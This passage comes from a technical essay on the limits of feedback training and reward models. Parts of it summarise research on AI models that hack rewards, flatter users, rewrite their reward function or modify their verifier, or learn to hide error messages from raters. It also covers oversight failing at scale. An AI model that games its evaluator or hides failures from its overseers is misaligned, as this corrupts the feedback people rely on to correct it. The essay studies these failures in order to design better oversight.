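In these cases the policy grows stronger through more optimisation. A policy may also be stronger because its underlying model is more capable, and the evidence for this case is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and were surprised to find that the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tried only two sizes, and they caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

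*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found a similar pattern at three policy sizes. Early in training, a weak grader was wrong about roughly 39% of the items it newly marked as met, and by the end that share had risen by about 25 percentage points. In the coding tasks of *SpecBench* (2026), models of all abilities passed nearly all the visible tests, but more capable models did better on hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores never closed completely. In contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an environment in which hacking appeared only above a certain model size.

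These results are compatible because a more capable model can reach more good outcomes and also more bad ones that score highly. A model that can do the task properly has less to gain from a flaw in the grader, but greater ability makes things worse when the model can exploit the flaw and still can't do the task. It is therefore safer to say that stronger optimisation demands finer distinctions from the evaluator than to say that a larger model does.

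*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a variant that had further reinforcement learning. On a test of reward hacking with software tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. This is suggestive, but it comes from one model family and one test.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) classes the sycophancy of OpenAI's deployed frontier chat models in 2025 as reward hacking. A sycophantic reply flatters the user or agrees with a mistake. The reward needed to distinguish replies that please people because they help from replies that merely please them, and it evidently did not. A starting model that didn't flatter users would seldom have tested that distinction. In a more drastic case, models trained on a specially designed series of exploitable tasks rewrote their own reward function in less than 1% of trials. *Assessing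 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers it uncertain whether such behaviour would arise under natural conditions.

### Making the evaluator more discriminating

In Ashby's terms, developers can either improve the evaluator's ability to tell outcomes apart or reduce the variety of outcomes it has to judge. The most direct way to improve the evaluator is to use larger reward models and more data, and a better grader helps for the same reason. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a panel of stronger graders judged that the policy trained with a weak grader was at its best at step 200, while the policy trained with a stronger grader was still improving at the end. But the panel still rejected some of the credit that the stronger grader gave.

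Developers can also combine several reward models in an ensemble, for instance by using the lowest of their scores. A bad reply then scores highly only if all the models overrate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites research in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. This would be expected if the models learned from the same judgements and so shared some errors.

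Fresh comparisons on the policy's current output address the problem more directly, because optimisation makes the reward model's worst errors more frequent, so people are more likely to see and correct them. If people judge 20 of the library assistant's original replies, they have only an 18% chance of seeing the invented return date. If they judge 20 replies, each chosen by the reward model from 64 candidates, they are almost certain to see it, because it now appears in nearly half the replies.

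Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeating this. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a gain in gold reward of

βd log k.

Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from 50 to 100. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at each stage and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues had not tested. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

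### Limiting what the policy can reach

The usual way to limit a policy's reach is to charge it for departing from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this rule gives each reply a probability proportional to

π₀(reply | prompt) × e^(reward/λ).

In the example of the 100 replies, the policy produces good replies 94% of the time with λ = 0.2, which is about the highest rate possible for any λ. The rate drops to 48% with λ = 0.05 and to 0.2% with λ = 0.02. The penalty works because there are 50 good replies and only one invention. The policy has to move much further from where it started to concentrate on the invention, and a score advantage of 0.2 outweighs the penalty for moving that far only if λ is small.

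If the invention scores 10 instead of 1.2, no value of λ produces good replies more than about 52% of the time. With a small penalty, the invention dominates the policy's replies, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also keeps the policy from learning much else. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the reward's errors are light-tailed (very large errors are extremely rare), loosening the penalty can bring arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, but it cautions that future sources of reward may not.

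The penalty also may not work better than stopping training sooner. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without a penalty, so its effect resembled early stopping. They add that this result may depend on the training settings. Both remedies also keep the policy near its starting model, which helps only if that model seldom exploits the evaluator already. In a simple simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training improved correctness when 10% of the responses the verifier accepted at the start were wrong. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the beginning.

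Finer distinctions offer no protection if the policy can remove them, so preventing the policy from modifying its evaluator is especially important. *Checking the Checkers* describes cases in which the policy could modify its verifier. Early attempts failed and the policy gave them up, but hacking later succeeded, most readily when honest work earned little reward.

Aouad and colleagues connect the two remedies by asking how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

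σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of the true rewards, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to any one prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. If K is measured in bits, one more bit of useful movement therefore takes about twice as many comparisons. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million nearly doubles the useful divergence but raises the maximum gain by only 38%.

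They tested this on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of humans. The best achievable gain rose very slowly with the data, as predicted. For the smallest proxy models, a formula with log M fitted about as well as one with the square root of log M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. The tests selected or reweighted finished replies instead of training a policy.

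### Whether the evaluator ever has to match the environment

Each bit of movement may thus require doubling the evidence behind the evaluator. If optimisation continues without limit, the evaluator might seem to need as much complexity as the environment.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closest to this conclusion. They consider a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes in a complex environment. To make such a reward safe, they argue, designers would have to convey an impractically large number of bits about their preferences. Random or simple behaviour is harmless under the same conditions, because reaching the terrible outcomes that earn a high reward takes competence. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. The argument assumes that the agent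 finds the best policy for its reward, and that optimising an arbitrary reward would usually leave people far worse off than they are now.

Even here, the bits describe people's preferences rather than the contents of the world. The same is true of the unhackable rewards of Skalse and colleagues. In the limit, an informative proxy has to rank policies exactly as the true reward does, but the true reward may ignore most of the environment. The requirement would again be as large as the environment only if people cared about every difference in it and their preferences followed no rule a reward model could generalise from.

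An evaluator that people keep updating may need to make very few distinctions at a time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a procedure in which the reward mentions only two attributes at each step: the one where a little more of the limited resource would do the most good, and the one where it would do the least. If the system leaves all other attributes unchanged, and returns diminish in the way their proof requires, repeating this leads to the best possible state however many attributes there are. In the staff-hours example, the reward would favour answering only until both tasks had ten hours. But somebody has to look at the current state before each step and identify those two attributes.

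## The human overseer: what must be seen, judged and passed on

In feedback training, an evaluator learns most of its distinctions from people. An overseer has to observe what the policy did, judge whether it was acceptable, and pass that judgement on to the training process. Suppose the library assistant tells a borrower that her reserved book is ready to collect. An overseer who can't look up the reservation doesn't know whether this is true. Another can look it up but doesn't know that the library holds reserved books for only three days, so can't judge the reply. A third has both pieces of information but can only choose between this reply and another, so can't report that both are wrong.

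The steps follow one another, so a later step can't recover what an earlier one has lost. A better form for reporting judgements doesn't help someone who saw the wrong thing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give three similar reasons why developers can't simply ask people to score everything an AI does. People may not see all of it. They may lack the competence to assess what they see, as with a difficult mathematical proof. Or they may understand it fully and still be unable to put a number on how good it is.

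### Recognising a good outcome

An overseer can often manage with far less ability than the policy needs. For example, a library borrower may have forgotten a book's title but would recognise its cover. The assistant may have to pick the book out from 100,000 titles, a choice of nearly 17 bits. The borrower only has to say yes or no when shown a book, and doesn't need to know how to search a catalogue.

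She also doesn't need to foresee which books the assistant will show her. Similarly, an overseer can check that the return date in a reply matches the library's records, and this test will work for books the library hasn't bought yet.

A good answer is harder to recognize when its effects lie in the future. If the assistant recommends a course of study, the overseer must predict its effects to judge the advice, which takes some of the same knowledge as giving it. Checking an answer can also take as much work as producing one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) recommends looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one, which implies that in some tasks they can't.

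### Answering an AI's questions in time

An overseer who responds to an AI directly needs requisite variety in the same sense as the policy does. Suppose that people supervise a deployed AI by answering its questions in real time. In the easiest case, the AI is completely truthful, notices every potential problem, and asks whenever it is unsure. Each disturbance is then a situation that makes it ask. As the system grows, the variety of these situations may exceed what people can think through, in which case they lose control even though the AI tries to keep them in control. But people may find ways to think faster, or the number of important decisions per hour may stay about the same as the system grows. There may also be only a limited amount to tell the AI about what people want, so that once they have told it, they no longer need to monitor it.

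The first three scenarios involve live supervision, where each answer has to arrive in time. Speed matters more in them than the number of different responses. Where refusing is always safe, the overseer needs only "yes" and "no", and is limited by the time available to work out which is right.

The fourth scenario involves training, or at least judgements that the AI can store and reuse. Suppose the library's staff can answer 120 questions an hour, and the assistant asks them about 1% of the enquiries it receives. At 10,000 enquiries an hour it asks 100 questions, and the staff can keep up. At 20,000 it asks 200, and 80 go unanswered. But if 70% of the questions repeat ones the staff have already answered, and the assistant can reuse those answers, only 60 of the 200 reach a person. Storage can therefore also produce the third scenario, which would otherwise require a good deal of luck.

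The fourth scenario is a good one if a short description of people's preferences is enough. But if an adequate description would be about as large as a detailed copy of a human brain, the AI might have to consult simulated people on every major decision. That would be live supervision again, with simulated people as the overseers. Human slowness alone therefore doesn't show that people must lose control. One also has to show that new questions will keep arriving faster than people can answer them, and that the old answers won't settle them.

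### Judging from a partial record

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what feedback training does when people see only part of what happened. It assumes that a rater forms a belief about the hidden part and scores the behaviour by its average value under that belief. The usual training method treats these scores as if the rater had seen everything, so it favours the policy that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best policy.

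In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on a graphics card. Raters see only a log. Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with an added instruction that suppresses error messages. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Suppose also that when the log ends after the drivers, raters think it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure. With one of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested, the values are:

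| What happened after the drivers | What the log adds | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | a success message | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped | nothing | 1 | −2 |
| Attempt failed, error logged | an error message | −4 | −4 |
| Attempt failed, error hidden | nothing | −5 | −2 |

Trying with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average, halfway between 11 and −4. Hiding errors is worth only 3 but looks like 4.5 to the rater, so training teaches the agent to hide them. This happens even though the rater already suspects a hidden failure half the time. The rater would have to suspect one more than five times in six before normal logging looked better.

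More suspicious raters can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, so the agent should stop after the drivers. If raters are 90% sure that a log ending there conceals a failure, stopping appears to them to be worth −4.4. Trying with normal logging is worth −2.5, and raters value it correctly. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping looks dishonest to the raters.

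Lang and colleagues call the first fault *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better because it makes raters overestimate it more. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Their theorem applies when the same events always produce the same record. If the policy that looks best is not optimal, and the optimal policy does not look best, the best-looking policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the optimal one. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them would not help.

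More raters would not help either, because they would all read the same log. In the table, the rater assigns the same value to stopping and to hiding a failure, although their true values differ by 6. A larger reward model would not fix this, because the judgements it learns from do not distinguish the two. Raters need more information before they judge, such as a full record of some attempts.

If developers know what raters believe, they can do better by treating each score as a judgement of what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four settings where standard training had produced the wrong policy. The correction produced the optimal policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. But some values may not show up in the feedback. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed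 errors, so developers can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from the scores. A reward function could give an enormous bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed and still fit every judgement perfectly.

Writing down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is also unrealistic, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs by features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment they recall, raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and rewarded it. If developers knew about this belief, they could credit the reward to grasping.

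The same idea applies to the library assistant. Suppose raters value replies for being correct and for being polite, and assume every polite reply is correct. If they see only polite replies and score each one 10, nobody can tell how much of the 10 is for politeness. If they also see a curt reply they believe is correct and score it 8, then correctness is worth 8 and politeness 2. Developers who discover that a polite reply was wrong can now value it at 2, although the rater gave it 10. In general, developers can recover the values if the raters' beliefs vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can actually occur.

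Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a full list of the features people use. They propose working with a broader set that can represent the true one, perhaps taken from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. The proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested it. It also shifts part of the burden from the raters to the developers, who have to know which replies were wrong.

### When judges disagree

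Judges who see everything may still want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define *hidden context* as anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, mood or instructions. In their example, a company trains an assistant to advise school students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American aid for poorer students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less.

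Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 point of value when the assistant mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants is worth 3.2 points on average. But comparisons record only which reply each student prefers, and 80% prefer the one that doesn't mention them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward models rank replies by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the others. Suppose three judges prefer reply A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. B wins only 40% against A but all of them against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a later review, notes that this method can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. If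 the developers had left out C, A would have won. The ranking therefore depends on which replies the developers compare as well as on what the judges want.

Hidden context does no harm if it adds the same kind of random error to every reply, because the reward model will still rank replies by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data, because two populations can give identical comparisons while differing in how strongly they feel.

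A test of the effect used a public dataset in which some judges had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward models were then given pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Comparisons used in training | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
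| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores per reply | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates the range of values a reply could have depending on the hidden context, and ranks replies by a value near the bottom of that range. This lowers the ranking of replies that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. It nearly halved the rate at which the combined model preferred the harmful reply, but slightly reduced accuracy.

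*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when groups of judges disagree, a single reward model learns the average of their preferences, weighted by how many judgements each group supplies. Suppose 90% of the library's judges prefer detailed replies to short ones 80% of the time, and the other 10% always prefer short ones. Detailed replies then win 72% of the comparisons. They would also win 72% if every judge preferred them 72% of the time, so the reward model would learn the same preference in both cases.

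Chakraborty and colleagues derive a minimum loss for a group with distinctive preferences, and this minimum rises as the group's share of the judges falls. They also trained a model on film reviews, where the majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model learned to be positive and ignored length. They propose learning a separate reward for each group and training the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. The policy still has to compromise between groups unless it can tell who is asking, for instance because the borrower says that a short answer will do.

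Disagreement of this kind seems to be common. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people assessed 900 replies from AI assistants, with about five people per reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while the agreement of o3, an OpenAI model, with the human average was 0.58. When the researchers examined the disagreements, they tended to side with o3, perhaps because the raters had spent little time or knew little about the subject. But a judge that predicts the average well may also miss whatever the average leaves out, so high agreement is not good evidence that minority preferences have survived.

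### How much a judgement can carry

Like a yes/no verdict, a comparison between two replies carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge picks the wrong reply at random with probability e, the most a comparison can carry is

1 + e log e + (1 − e) log(1 − e)

bits, with logarithms to base 2. At an error rate of 10%, this is 0.53. The help desk's trainer, who needed at least 223 error-free verdicts, would now need about 420.

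| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Most that one verdict can carry | Verdicts needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 223 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | about 420 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | about 1,180 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | about 7,700 |
| 50% | 0 bits | no number is enough |

Simple methods take many more verdicts than this. If the trainer asked each of the 223 questions three times and went with the majority, about six answers would still be wrong. Asking each question eleven times would get all of them right about 94% of the time, but would take 2,453 verdicts. To get near 420, the trainer needs to ask later questions that also check earlier answers.

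The calculation also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If every judge makes the same mistake about the same log, asking eleven of them doesn't correct it. A judge who was always wrong would be as informative as one who was always right, provided the trainer knew this and reversed the verdicts. Modelling raters' beliefs is an attempt to use systematic errors in this way.

A score out of 100 can carry much more information than a comparison, but people give such scores inconsistently. Suppose two replies truly differ by 2 points, and a judge's scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The better reply then gets the higher score only 56% of the time. If the judge can compare the replies side by side and estimate the difference with a standard deviation of about 2 points, the judge picks the better one 84% of the time, and the order of the replies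 carries about forty times as much information. This advantage depends on similar replies being easier to compare than to score, so a judge who silently scores each reply and then picks the higher number gains nothing.

Comparisons also discard the strength of a preference, which the poorer students needed to convey. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that fitting a reward to numerical scores recovers the average value of each reply even with hidden context. Developers therefore have to weigh the errors in scores against the loss of preference strength in comparisons, and neither format is better for every purpose. Richer formats could convey more per judgement.

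Even a single judge's score and written comments may convey different things. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI read four reviewers' critiques from a machine-learning conference and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Either the AI misread the critiques, or some reviewers had doubts that lowered their scores but that they left out of their critiques.

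### Accuracy and range

Feedback can be inaccurate or too narrow. Inaccurate feedback rewards behaviour that nobody wants, as when raters reward an agent for hiding its errors. Feedback is too narrow when the developers never tried the policy in the kinds of situation where it goes wrong. Even if raters correctly judged the library assistant's response to every enquiry about loans, their verdicts would not settle how it handles a complaint about a librarian.

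With a fixed number of judgements, covering a wider range of enquiries means judging each one less accurately. With 1,000 judgements and an error rate of 10%, the library could judge 1,000 enquiries once each, or judge 200 enquiries five times each and take the majority, which would cut the error rate to about 0.9% if the errors were independent. Range is valuable because each new kind of situation can rule out policies that behaved well in all the earlier ones. Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they look for inputs that make the policy misbehave and train on those.

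Developers can't safely test whether an AI would seize control by giving it a real opportunity, and they can't show it a world that doesn't exist yet. They can build imitations of these situations, but good behaviour in an imitation is weak evidence if the AI can recognise it as one. How accurate and broad the feedback has to be depends on its purpose. Judges who overrate politeness, for example, may make an assistant flattering without making it dangerous.

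### Whether AI assistance extends human judgement

If people can't judge a policy's work unaided, an AI might help them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, the company's language model. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. An AI that searched the web for evidence was right 87.7% of the time.

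The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Giving the raters just these sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping the raters with the difficult sentences. Only one clearly improved accuracy. Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did very well on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate,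 avoided this over-reliance but did not help either.

The combined system reached 91.3% with the evidence-only help and majority voting. If the errors were random and equally common in both directions, each verdict would carry up to 0.57 bits of information for training the policy, compared with 0.19 for a single unaided rater. Most of this gain comes from the AI's own judgements.

It is less certain how much of the improvement came from assistance, because raters from the earlier rounds could take part in the round that produced the 91.3%, so some of it may come from practice. In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, and combining their votes with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy. By then the evidence no longer helped raters significantly, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Help that works for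 beginners may therefore need to change or stop as they improve.

Other results are also mixed. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an AI that points out flaws in other models' work, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also report that debate has helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 204 people checked the paperwork for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. With AI assistance, they found at least as many of the defects as without it for six of the seven legal requirements, and raised no more false alarms for any of the seven. They sometimes relied on the AI too much but caught most of its mistakes.

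Assistance can also make judges agree more without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four people who rated a paper after reading the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers' scores ranged from 3 to 8. With only four people, this could be chance. But if a shared critique does make judges agree more, a majority vote among them will correct fewer errors, because they will tend to be wrong about the same things.

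None of these experiments tests people on work that no human could judge. Jain and colleagues took the correct answers from especially careful human raters, so a person with enough time and skill could assess every sentence in their study. Their results show that assistance can bring ordinary raters closer to the careful raters' standard. For work beyond the best human judges, researchers would have no such answers to compare with, and would find it much harder to notice that the assisted judges were confidently wrong.

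## The whole loop: how the contributions combine

Developers pretrain a policy on an enormous amount of text, and often train it on worked examples too, before it learns from its judges' feedback. Requisite variety belongs to the loop as a whole only if one part can make up for a shortage in another, which depends on how the parts are connected.

### Sources that add up

When several selectors narrow down the same set, the total selection, in bits, cannot exceed the sum of their separate selections. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* illustrates this with a pack of cards. Picking one card from 52 takes 5.7 bits, so if one person supplies two bits and another three, somebody still has to supply at least 0.7. The total can be less than the sum because selections can overlap. If the first person says "hearts" and the second says "red", the second has added nothing.

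Ashby called it supplementation when one selector completes the work of another. In his example, a husband decides that a new car must cost less than £1,000, his wife narrows the choice to two models, and she tosses a coin to decide between them. The coin supplies the last bit of selection, but tossing it makes sense only if either car would do. If one of them had faulty brakes, the couple would buy it half the time.

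Like the coin, random sampling in feedback training adds no information about which replies people want. A model's samples can still be much better than chance, because only the draw is random, and the probabilities it uses reflect the model's earlier training.

| Source | What it can supply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | language, general facts, ways of solving problems | rarely covers one library's own rules |
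| Demonstrations | complete replies that people consider good | somebody has to be able to write them |
| Human judgements | which of the sampled replies people prefer | depends on what the judges see and know |
| Automatic checks | whether an answer passes a test | covers only what the test covers |
| Random sampling | different replies to judge | no information about which is better |

At the help desk with 64 kinds of request and sixteen replies, pretraining and the judges can each supply part of the information needed. Identifying the right assignment of replies to requests takes 222.6 bits. Suppose the starting model already groups the requests correctly into sixteen groups of four that share a reply, perhaps because their wording is similar, but does not know which reply belongs to which group. There are 16! ways to match groups with replies, so the judges must supply 44.3 bits. Pretraining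 has supplied the other 178.3.

The shares can be far more unequal than this. In the penny-stamp exercise, the Queen's choice among three designs supplies about 1/31,000 of the bits in the finished stamp. Her choice still decides which stamp the country gets, but if all three designs show the wrong price, she cannot correct it by choosing.

Ashby compared such arrangements to a crane, whose driver can lift a heavy load by moving a handle because an engine supplies the power. He thought a crane's users should think of it as an amplifier, but its designers should remember that it isn't one. Developers of feedback training are in the designers' position, so they need to know where the selection they did not supply came from and whether that source had any information about what they wanted.

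### Stages in series

Sources add up only if each brings information of its own. What the overseer wants reaches the policy through a chain of labels, reward model and scores. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies to such chains. If C depends on A only through B, then

I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B) and I(A; C) ≤ I(B; C),

where I is the mutual information between two things, in bits. A later stage can lose information about the overseer's wishes, but it cannot create any. The narrowest stage therefore limits the whole chain.

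Suppose the library has adopted one of sixteen equally likely schemes for fines, which is four bits of information. The staff know the scheme, but the labelling form records only whether the library charges children, which eight of the sixteen schemes do. However many forms the staff fill in, the reward model can learn only one bit about the scheme, and the policy trained on it can learn no more. Eight schemes remain possible, so an assistant that guesses among them will be right one time in eight. Hiring more staff or training a larger reward model would not help, but giving the assistant the text of the scheme would, because that information would not have to pass through the form.

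Errors also accumulate along a chain. Suppose a judge gives the wrong yes/no verdict 10% of the time, the reward model reverses 10% of the verdicts it receives, and the update to the policy reverses 10% of the scores. If the errors are independent, the verdict carries at most 0.53 bits about what is right, the score 0.32 and the update 0.20. A real reward model can do better by pooling many labels, and may be right more often than any single judge. The rule still holds, because it limits the reward model to the information in all the labels together, plus whatever it learned in pretraining.

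Together, the two rules show why the loop's total can be sufficient while one link is too narrow. In the fines example, pretraining may have supplied the assistant with billions of bits, but they concern grammar, arithmetic and libraries in general, and none of them can replace the three bits that are missing. The sum of selections can therefore show that a loop is adequate only if we count the bits separately for each thing the loop must settle.

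### How one judgement rules out many policies

A verdict on one reply to one request tests a feature that many assignments share, so a trainer can eliminate many of the help desk's 10^67 possible assignments at once. Testing them one by one would be like the search Ashby describes, in which someone examines the universe atom by atom. A verdict of "right" eliminates fifteen sixteenths of the assignments, and even "wrong" eliminates one sixteenth, which is more than 10^65. Neither is as good as Ashby's ideal of halving the possibilities each time, but both share its advantage of eliminating many possibilities in one step.

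Generalisation reduces the number of verdicts needed. If the starting model treats the four requests in a group alike, a verdict about one of them also settles the same reply for the other three. Trying the replies one by one then takes 135 verdicts on average instead of 540. Crossing off each reply once its group is found reduces this to about 73. The judge needs to see only a quarter of the kinds of request. But if the model has grouped a request wrongly, it will apply a verdict that is correct for one request to another where it is wrong, and the judge may never notice.

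The search is also much faster if the parts of a system can be corrected separately. Ashby imagined a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, which gives about 10^70 settings. If each input controls its own part of the machine, and the tester can see whether that part works, 24 trials per input are always enough, or 1,200 in all. Ashby called such a machine reducible and observed that most of the world is reducible too; turning a page, for example, doesn't change the lights or move the table.

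Feedback training benefits when a policy is reducible in this sense, so that correcting its replies about renewals does not change its replies about fines. Developers cannot assume this, because the same parameters of a neural network contribute to both kinds of reply.

### How many bits the reward supplies

When a program checks only the final answer, each attempt produces one verdict, however long the reasoning was. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates on this basis that reinforcement learning supplies about one bit of information per attempt. Training on written examples supplies an amount that grows with the number of tokens. If an attempt is thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning supplies roughly a thousand times less information per token than training on written examples.

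The company tested whether this means the update can be small. It trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the verdicts could supply at most 320,000 bits. The researchers trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, and left the model's own weights unchanged. The smallest adapter, with about 3 million parameters, matched the performance of training the whole model. By the same calculation, the verdicts on the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

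The result is consistent with the estimate but does not closely confirm it, since 3 million parameters could store far more than 320,000 bits. One bit per attempt is also the maximum. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, each verdict carries only 0.08 bits on average. The estimate counts only the verdicts, but the developers' choice of problems may also convey something about what they want.

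Pretraining works on a much larger scale. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts GPT-4's capacity at about 3 × 10^13 bits, or about three bits per token of training data. That is more than five million times the figure for R1-Zero's verdicts. The comparison is rough, because it involves two different models and because capacity differs from information learned, but it suggests that the verdicts' share of a trained model is far smaller than the Queen's share of the stamp.

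### Training on one example, wrong answers and coin flips

Some experiments have reduced the information in the reward much further. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a series of progressively worse rewards. Before training it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. After 300 training steps, its score had risen as follows:

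| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The correct answer to a single problem is an expression too short to convey how to solve hundreds of others. A coin flip conveys nothing about which answers are right, so by the rule for stages in series, none of the 21.4 points can be due to information in the reward. Rewarding one answer in a thousand at random, instead of half, brought a similar improvement at a different speed. Never giving a reward changed nothing, because the algorithm then has nothing to adjust.

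The results depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues found that OLMo2-7B improved significantly only when it was rewarded for correct answers, and that rewarding at random or rewarding wrong answers almost never improved models outside the Qwen family. Training on one example also often failed to improve those models.

Part of the difference comes from the Qwen model's habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its solutions although it could not run the code. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share with code to about 90% or more, even with spurious rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that much of the effect of training on these models is that they use code more. But if the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the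 same, using code every time would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. That is about half the gain from the coin flips, so something else must have improved as well.

### Where the gains came from

In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how much one training update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, but one with a probability of 0.01 only to 0.012. Random rewards raise and lower tokens' probabilities regardless of merit, and clipping then tends to favour tokens that were already likely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this, calculating that the bias from clipping is too small to serve as a learning signal. They find that clipping makes the policy less random, but that this alone does not improve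 performance.

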